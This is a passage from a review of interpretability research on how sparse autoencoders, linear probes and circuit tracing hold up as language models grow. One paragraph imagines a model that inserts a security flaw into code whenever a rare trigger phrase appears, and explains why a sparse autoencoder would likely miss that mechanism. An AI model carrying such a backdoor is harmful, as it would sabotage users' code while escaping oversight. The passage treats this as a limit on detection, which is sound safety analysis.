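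The mechanisms that use these features may also have a long tail. In an online discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of its authors expected to end up with an enormous sparse network in which "each node does some really boring tiny thing".

### The part that does not shrink

If the unexplained part were only a long tail of rare features, larger dictionaries would steadily reduce it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a linear function that predicts the SAE's error (what it fails to reproduce, commonly called "dark matter") from the model's original activations.

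If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is missing a feature, a linear function of the model's original activations should be able to predict the resulting error. For example, if the SAE's dictionary has no entry for Croydon, a London borough, its error on text about Croydon will include the Croydon direction. A linear function can pick out that direction because it is still in the original activations. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

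The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size while dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active entries per token was fixed. It shrank when more entries could be active. In other layers it also seemed to shrink somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

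The unpredictable part of the error seems to differ in kind from the predictable part. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE for the unpredictable part missed 59% of the variation, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing which entries to activate cut the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

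### Missing features, missing structure or noise

Olah's explanation, that the remainder consists of ordinary features too rare to find, fits the boroughs and the linearly predictable half of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports his explanation for the predictable half. It trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone, so that their entries could represent medical concepts. These SAEs left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. Most of the remaining error was unpredictable, and rare features don't explain that kind well.

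An SAE may be unable to express some of the model's structure. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which an SAE has to approximate with many separate directions. Michaud and colleagues worry that SAEs could lower their loss by covering common curves ever more finely instead of learning rare features. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up most of the entries. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, their toy SAEs stopped adding entries early. Shi and colleagues add that curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent error, since an SAE with enough entries can approximate a curve as closely as one likes.

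Gao and colleagues suggested a third possibility, that some of the remainder is unstructured noise. That part would need no explanation, and the floor would be no cause for concern. *ScopeSAE* (2026) partly supports this. Its SAE reconstructions sometimes led to better predictions than the original activations, because the SAE had removed material unrelated to the prediction. But it had also removed useful material, and restoring that lowered the loss by a further 0.111. Engels and colleagues also found that the predictable and unpredictable parts each raised Gemma's loss roughly in proportion to their size. If the unpredictable part were harmless noise, removing it should have barely raised the loss.

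The remainder is probably a mixture of rare features that the dictionary misses and errors caused by the form of the SAE. Larger models would learn more rare features, so the first part would grow unless dictionaries grew enough to include them. A better method might shrink the second part at every model size. Repeating the test by Engels and colleagues on models that differ only in size would help to show which part grows.

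### How much of the remainder comes from the tool

Later work has reduced the added loss without finding many new concepts. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) slightly retrained the language model to work with its SAE, which cut the added loss by 30% to 55%. However, the SAE then describes an altered model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) left the model unchanged and briefly retrained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. Adding a small correction after the original SAE achieved about 60% of the improvement from retraining it. A correction that small can't contain millions of missing features, so some of the added loss must come from simple distortions in the reconstruction.

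The choice of measure can also hide most of what remains unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few activations are enormous. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. An SAE reproduced that direction almost perfectly, so it explained 99.96% of the total variation while missing 33% of the variation in all other directions. Those directions hold only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of that is about 0.04%.

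When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the damage to predictions fell by up to 44%. That direction accounts for only 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 9B, so an uncorrected comparison with Qwen would make Qwen look far better explained than it is. Comparisons between model sizes need the same correction, because models within a family can also differ in how much of the variation one direction accounts for.

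### Rare mechanisms and average loss

Even a tiny remainder could contain something important, because the loss is an average over all text. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into code whenever it sees a certain phrase, which appears once in 100 million tokens. That is well below the frequency threshold for Sonnet's largest dictionary, so the SAE would probably have no feature for the phrase. If leaving the mechanism out raised the loss on those tokens by 10, the average would rise by only 0.0000001, so an SAE that missed the mechanism would score almost the same as one that captured it.

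A perfect reconstruction wouldn't guarantee understanding either. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited entries could give every possible activation vector its own entry and make no error. Such an SAE would list everything the model had ever represented without showing what the items have in common.

A lower reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also does not make it much easier to predict what the features do together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B on three simple language tasks. It tested how well the effects of individual features predict the effect of changing several at once. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how often the predictions got the direction of the change wrong (−0.11 to −0.01). A direct measure of how far the combined effect departs from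 the sum of the individual effects correlated more strongly with these mistakes (0.27 to 0.43).

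## Probes for truth, space, time and world state

Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a weighted sum of a model's activations predicts a concept people already have, such as longitude or truth. With an SAE, they have to work out what the features mean after training it. Researchers can probe small and large models with the same labelled examples, which makes the models easier to compare, although a higher score for the larger model can still have several causes.

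### Fitting and checking a probe

To probe for location, a researcher runs thousands of place names through a model and records one layer's activations at the last token of each name. The activations form a table *A*, with a row per place and a column per dimension, and the known coordinates form a second table *Y*. The researcher then chooses the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

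The first part is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of individual examples. For a yes-or-no property such as truth, the usual probe computes a probability

*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)),

where *h* is the activation vector, μ is the average activation vector and σ turns any number into a probability. If the probe works, researchers call *w* the model's "truth direction".

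A probe with as many weights as examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so a good score on the examples used for fitting means little. One dataset of true and false statements described below has 354 entries, while the smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 dimensions. Researchers therefore score probes on new examples, but these may share words with the old ones. One control is to give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and fit the probe again. If the probe still does well on new sentences, it can succeed just by memorising words. A second control is to fit the probe without a whole category, such as every place in one country, and then test it on that category.

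Another control is to probe a copy of the model with random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using Llama 3.1 8B and statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 1.0 for the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 for the random copy, so the probes must be detecting something the model learned.

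A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. To test whether it does, researchers push the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed Llama 2 models for the locations of places and the dates of events, using six datasets of about 20,000 to 40,000 names each. The scores below are the share of the variation in coordinates or dates that a linear probe predicted for names it was not trained on.

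| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Every probe score rose with model size in Llama 2. Scores also rose in the Pythia family, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but were much lower than Llama 2's. The largest Pythia model is about as big as the smallest Llama 2, so the number of parameters can't explain that gap. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the cause is the amount of training data, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama 2.

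A higher score could mean that a model represents location more readably, or just that it has learned where more places are. A nonlinear probe helps distinguish these because it can also find information stored less readably. On places worldwide, it beat the linear probe by only 0.016, 0.020 and 0.015 at the three sizes. Location was therefore already almost entirely linear at 7 billion parameters, and the larger models seem mainly to have more of the information. The large relative gain for New York City, where most places are obscure, fits this explanation.

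The probe may also have learned some of the geography, rather than reading it all from the model. Suppose a model has a feature for each country but no map. A probe could roughly estimate most places' latitudes by adding up these features, each weighted by its country's average latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out one country, state or period at a time from the probe's training data. For each held-out name, they measured the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.5.

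| Held out | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| A US state | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| A New York borough | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| A century of deaths | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| A decade of releases | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| A year of headlines | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

When countries and states were held out of the probes' training data, a tenfold increase in model parameters made almost no difference to accuracy. The probes put held-out countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place. Predictions for held-out decades did improve with model size, but this is an easier test because a missing decade usually lies between two in the training data. There is therefore good evidence that larger models store more locations, but little evidence that they better represent how those locations relate to each other.

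Larger models also have an advantage because they are wider. Llama 2 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so its probe has twice as many weights as the 7B model's and can memorise more. Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights, using only the directions along which the activations vary most. They needed about a dozen directions to put names in roughly the right order, because the first several mainly separated types of name, such as cities and landmarks. They needed many more to predict exact coordinates. Comparing models at the same number of directions is fairer than giving each probe the full width.

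Llama 2 7B does use some of this information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron that tracks release dates, and when they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out.

### True and false statements

Truth is a harder test of abstraction than location, because a truth direction should work on any topic. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted Llama 2's activations on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the 7B model, statements about numbers clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

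Probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations as true or false, whichever fitting method the researchers used. The probes detected more than whether text was plausible. For negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the model often assigns a higher probability to the false version, and probes fitted to plausibility did worse than chance on such datasets.

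A simple calculation shows how truth could separate in opposite directions. Suppose a model represents truth with strength *s*, and the association between two words, such as "Paris" and "France", with strength *r* in a perpendicular direction. In plain statements about cities, the true ones are also the ones with associated words. A probe that takes the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones will therefore point partly along both directions. In negated statements the association is reversed, so the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements is proportional to

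*s*² − *r*².

The probe gets negated statements backwards unless truth is stronger than association. A gradual increase in *s* could therefore look like a truth direction suddenly appearing between two model sizes. A small model that fails the test may still represent truth, only more weakly than association. Fitting the probe to plain and negated statements together cancels the association, and Marks and Tegmark found that this improved transfer.

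Bao and colleagues tested transfer to negated statements in more models, using six topics. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics, base version | Topics, chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

One paper concludes that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Llama 3.1 8B did as well as Llama 2 13B and far better than Llama 2 7B, so capability or training predicts success better than size does. But the criterion for success is weak, since an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, would meet it.

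Results also depend on which layer is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Probes fitted to plain statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 12, a direction that reverses with negation and one that doesn't explained about equal shares of the variation related to truth. Bao and colleagues read the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so they might have missed a separation between truth and association that appears only in deeper layers.

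Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were also less universal on harder statements. For claims that require arithmetic or counting, the directions appeared later and probes transferred poorly. Even telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction. The models they tested had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, so a larger model might have a direction that covers more kinds of claim.

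A truth direction doesn't require a large model. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) produced one in a one-layer transformer. Their training text grouped true statements with other true ones and false with false, so recognising whether earlier statements were true helped the model predict what came next. The model quickly memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false. A larger model might therefore have a clearer truth direction because it is further along in learning, rather than because it has more capacity.

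### Changing what a model treats as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the 13B and 70B models use these directions. They added the probe's direction to the models' activations on false Spanish translations and measured how far this moved the models towards answering "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones.

| Probe fitted to | Method | 13B | 70B |
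|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Plausible and implausible text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The larger model responded more strongly in three of the four rows for truth probes, but the smaller one did in the first. So whether the response grows or shrinks with scale depends on how the researcher fits the probe. In the last row, a direction for plausible text, which is a poor guide to truth, changed the answers about as much as the truth directions did, possibly because plausibility and truth nearly coincide for these translations. An intervention can therefore show that a direction affects the answer without showing that the direction is labeled correctly.

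### How many neurons a feature needs

A probe can use thousands of neurons at once, so a good score doesn't mean any single neuron is easy to understand. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to at most *k* neurons and lowered *k* from 256 to 1. They did this for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe still works with one neuron, the feature is highly concentrated.

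On average, features became more concentrated as models grew, but some did not. Larger models tended to use fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" took about the same number at every size, and some of the simplest properties of text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models split some features. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Each neuron would be more specific, but a probe for "all capitals" would need several of them, so the feature would look less concentrated in the larger model.

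The search is also more likely to find a neuron that matches the researcher's label in a larger model, because there are more neurons to check. The smallest model has about 12,000 and the largest about 524,000, over 40 times as many. A neuron that matches well may also have less effect on a larger model's performance. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model, presumably because the larger model has other neurons that do some of the same work.

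A neuron that closely matches a familiar concept can still represent a different one. In the largest model, one neuron responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Gurnee and colleagues warn that models may not divide up language in ways familiar to people.

### Longer training and the shape of representations

More training can improve a model's representation without any change in the model's size. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained transformers with about 142,000 parameters on sequences of three symbols. A hidden process with three states generated the symbols, so the best possible predictor would track the probability of each state. Farrugia-Roberts used a linear probe to read these probabilities from the last layer. Over roughly the first 30 million training steps, the probe's error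 and the model's prediction error both fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

In one model trained for 100 million steps, probe error eventually stopped falling, rose and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't compute the ideal probabilities exactly and converges to something slightly different. If a representation were a point moving along a line from 10 towards 0, with the ideal at 1, its distance from the ideal would fall from 9 to 0 and then rise to 1. Rising probe error may therefore mean that a model is approaching a different solution from the one the researcher had in mind, rather than getting worse. Farrugia-Roberts didn't vary the number of parameters, so we don't know whether larger models would get closer to the ideal.

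Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026) found that model size did affect whether distances between a layer's activations reflect the directions from which the model reads its predictions. Pythia models with up to 1,024 dimensions progressively lost this match in their late layers during training, even as their predictions improved, while those with at least 2,048 kept it. The match returned when Xu removed a few dominant directions, so the small models still had the underlying structure.

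This claim about scale shouldn't be given much weight. Xu rewrote the paper in November as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, dropping the claim from the abstract and adding a warning against judging representations by distance. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, "cup" and "glass" may be almost equally likely, so a tiny change in their relative scores can reverse the prediction, while a much larger change to the scores of unlikely words makes no difference. In ten models from 70 million to about 8 billion parameters, changing representations along the directions that the final step amplifies least had several times as much effect on predictions as random changes of the same length.

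### Choosing the right variables for Othello

The choice of labels can matter more than any effect of model size found so far. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's black and white discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The model also did well on openings the researchers had removed from its training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

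Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, only slightly better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The model therefore seemed to represent the board in a complicated, nonlinear way.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. In their tests, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75% with black, white and empty.

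The reason is that colour depends on two things at once. Let *m* be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

*c* = *m* × *t*.

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, so a linear probe for colour can identify the empty squares but does little better than chance on the others. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

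The new labels also gave the researchers a simple way to control the model. When they added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to flip a disc, the model's list of legal moves averaged 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the added direction.

Changing the labels raised the probe's score from 75% to 99.6% without any change to the network. If larger models use variables that people haven't thought of, probes with familiar labels could make those models look more tangled than they are. People may have no label to try for some concepts, such as those in chess programs stronger than any person.

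Finding the board representation did not fully explain how the model chooses its moves. Late in the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also has a simpler method for nearly full boards, perhaps one that checks only whether an empty square has certain neighbours. But altering the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves to match, so the model seems to use both methods.

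## Whether circuits found in small models carry over to large ones

A probe or an SAE can find what a model represents, but not how the model gets from input to answer. Researchers trace circuits to learn that, and they have done much of the most detailed tracing in small models. If large models work the same way, researchers won't have to start again with each new model.

Three things could carry over. The *method* carries over if the same experiments give usable results in a larger model. A *motif* carries over if the larger model uses the same kinds of parts in the same order. The *exact circuit* carries over if the same components keep the same functions. An exact circuit can only carry over within one model, between points in its training or between tasks, because separate models share no components.

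### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find the answer is to list the names, cross out the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, by an average of 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

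The researchers focused on attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a *query* from the current token and a *key* from each earlier token. It then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

Researchers use *activation patching* to find which heads matter. They run the model on two prompts, record a component's activation in one run and insert it into the other. If the answer changes, the component carries information that the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching, which sends the inserted activation only along chosen routes. This let them tell whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Their second prompt had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

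They started at the output and worked backwards:

- *Name movers* have the largest direct effect on the answer. At the end of the sentence, these three heads attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to.
- *S-inhibition heads* change the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John", the subject. These four heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself.
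- *Duplicate-token heads* and *induction heads* supply that position. They are active at the second "John" and locate the first. Induction heads also appear in many other contexts, where they continue repeated patterns: after "A B … A", they predict "B".

The circuit has 26 heads, including those in three other groups. When the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average on sentences with unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the original gap.

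If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

The account still has gaps. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the score gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the worst set produced a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the original gap. They didn't analyse the MLPs, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons, although disabling all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

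### The same steps in larger models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large, and found all the same groups of heads. But one group worked differently. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of any name they attend to, including the right one, which makes its answers less confident. In GPT-2 medium, the corresponding head attends only to the second "John" and so lowers only the wrong name. This helps the model answer correctly, the opposite of the role that the small model's label would suggest. The head had more effect on the answer than any other in the circuit.

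In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. Patching each component separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the importance of every connection at once. They then looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance. Besides the indirect-object task, they studied three others: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

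Name movers appeared at a similar point in training at every model size, after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. This was while the models were learning the indirect-object task or just before.

The algorithm also stayed much the same. For each step, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling everything that could contribute to that step. For example, if disabling everything lowered the score gap by 3.0 and disabling the expected heads lowered it by 2.1, those heads accounted for 70% of the step. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the heads expected to produce the final answer accounted for more than 70% of that step, and the heads expected at earlier steps generally accounted for more than half of theirs. There were small differences between sizes. For instance, larger models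 used duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model did not.

The heads that performed each step often changed, even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model did the task as well as before. So a list of which heads do what can go out of date during training while the description of the steps remains correct. Circuits in larger models kept more of the same components over time, so such a list stays accurate for longer.

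Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for the indirect-object and verb tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. With just six Pythia models in this range, only the 0.9 correlation is statistically significant. If the trend is real, a researcher who knows the algorithm from a small model will still have more parts to find in a large one.

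### Reuse across tasks

Merullo and colleagues point out that if a model had a separate circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They therefore compared the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a task that looks quite different. In that task, the prompt lists coloured objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

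Of the 32 attention heads in GPT-2 medium that were important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 were important for both. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share only about two. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit has almost nothing in common with the circuit for completing years.

Most of the differences were in the middle of the circuit. To answer the question about colours, the model used *content gatherers*, heads that pass on which object the question is about. The inhibition heads were active too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. The model got 49.6% of the questions right. When the researchers adjusted four heads to work as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the indirect-object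 circuit.

This is good evidence that one circuit can serve several tasks. If large models reuse their circuits in the same way, the number of circuits to trace will grow more slowly than the number of tasks the models can do. But a comparison within one fairly small model can't show whether reuse becomes more or less common with size.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do this:

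| Parameters | Correct when giving the letter | Correct when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

On four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, the 7-billion-parameter model contains the information to answer some of the questions but can't match the answers to their letters. It therefore had no circuit for this matching that could be compared with the larger model's. The experiment mainly tested whether the method for finding circuits carries over to larger models.

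Lieberum and colleagues narrowed the last stage of the circuit down to 13 MLPs and 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads. These components account for 80% of the direct effects in favour of the right answer. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 components with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. Some of the heads, called *correct-letter heads*, attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. Others promote one particular letter or attend to all four about equally.

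The correct-letter heads depend on earlier heads that collect information from the text of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues called these content gatherers, and Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name for heads with a similar role in GPT-2 medium. Chinchilla is about 200 times larger than GPT-2 medium and was doing a different task, so this is some of the better evidence that a motif carries over. However, most of the Chinchilla circuit remains untraced, including how the model determines which answer is right.

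Explaining what information the heads use was harder. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce the correct-letter heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads work less well. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item", whatever its label. They then changed the questions to test this:

- Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory line made no significant difference.
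- With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute at all.

The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and the specific letters A to D. The explanation that worked for ordinary exam questions was only partly right for slightly unusual ones.

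Chinchilla's size may not be the reason its explanation breaks down, because the indirect-object circuit, found in a much smaller model, has similar problems. In the sentences that repeat "Mary", the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover. Researchers would have to test circuits in small and large models on equally unusual inputs to find out whether explanations break down more easily as models grow.

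### Attribution graphs

An attention head can have several unrelated functions, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace circuits between features instead. They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace the MLPs with these features to get a *replacement model*, whose parts are easier to interpret.

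The replacement model only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the two had the same top prediction in about half of the test cases, which excluded very easy predictions. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features miss. They also make the attention heads attend to the same places as in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but the error nodes can't be interpreted.

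With attention fixed, the contribution of one feature to another is simply

the first feature's activation × the weight of the connection between them.

The features and their contributions form an *attribution graph*. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least important parts. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then suppress or strengthen features in the original model to check whether the effects match the graph.

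Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

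The 18-layer model has similar families of features for addition, but they are less precise, and it gets 98.6% of these problems right, while Haiku gets 100%. The motif carried over and became clearer in the more capable model, as Olah's curve would predict. However, the replacement model was less accurate for Haiku. Its error was 21.7% with 30 million features, compared with 11.5% with 10 million features for the 18-layer model. It also used more features, an average of 235 per token compared with 88. Haiku's addition features may be easier to read even though more of its computation is missing from the graphs.

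Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the rate is hard to quantify, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is for Haiku alone, so it doesn't show whether the success rate falls as models get larger.

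Some failures of attribution graphs come from error nodes. When Haiku read a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. Other failures come from holding attention patterns fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of features marking option B as correct, but not how it had picked that option. Two years earlier, activation patching had revealed more about how Chinchilla answered this kind of question. Attribution graphs would probably also miss the main step of the indirect-object circuit, in which some heads change where others attend.

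It can also be hard to tell whether a circuit found on one prompt is also used on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Two graphs could therefore show the same mechanism with no features in common. The researchers get around this by grouping similar features by hand, which takes a lot of work. When Anthropic publicly released its tracing software, it included graphs it had not yet analysed.

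### Whether simple tasks are a fair test

Researchers often choose tasks because they are easy to trace. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, partly because the answer is a single token, success is easy to score and there is earlier work to compare with. Tigges and colleagues needed tasks that even small models could learn, and all but the smallest model performed about equally well. If a simple algorithm already solves a task, a different one would do little to improve a larger model's performance.

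Circuits may carry over only for tasks like these, which have one obvious solution. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, would show different trends. More optimistically, models may build their solutions to harder tasks from the same general-purpose parts, such as induction heads and content gatherers.

Addition is a useful case because there is more than one way to do it. People usually learn to add the last digits and carry, but both of Anthropic's models combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit. That shared method favours the view that circuits carry over from small models to large ones. But both models come from one company, and similar training data might explain the match.

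Much-studied circuits are also a poor test of automated tracing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and its main groups of heads, citing published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic. An AI agent that seems to discover this circuit may be recalling it from its training data, and could do much worse on a large model that nobody has analysed.

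Abilities that appear only in large models are harder to test, because there is no small circuit to compare with. But some of these abilities may not need a large model. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller Chinchilla models fail at multiple choice because such questions are rare in their training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. If so, researchers could train a small model on many more of these questions and check whether it develops correct-letter heads too.

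## Whether large networks come to represent the world in the same way

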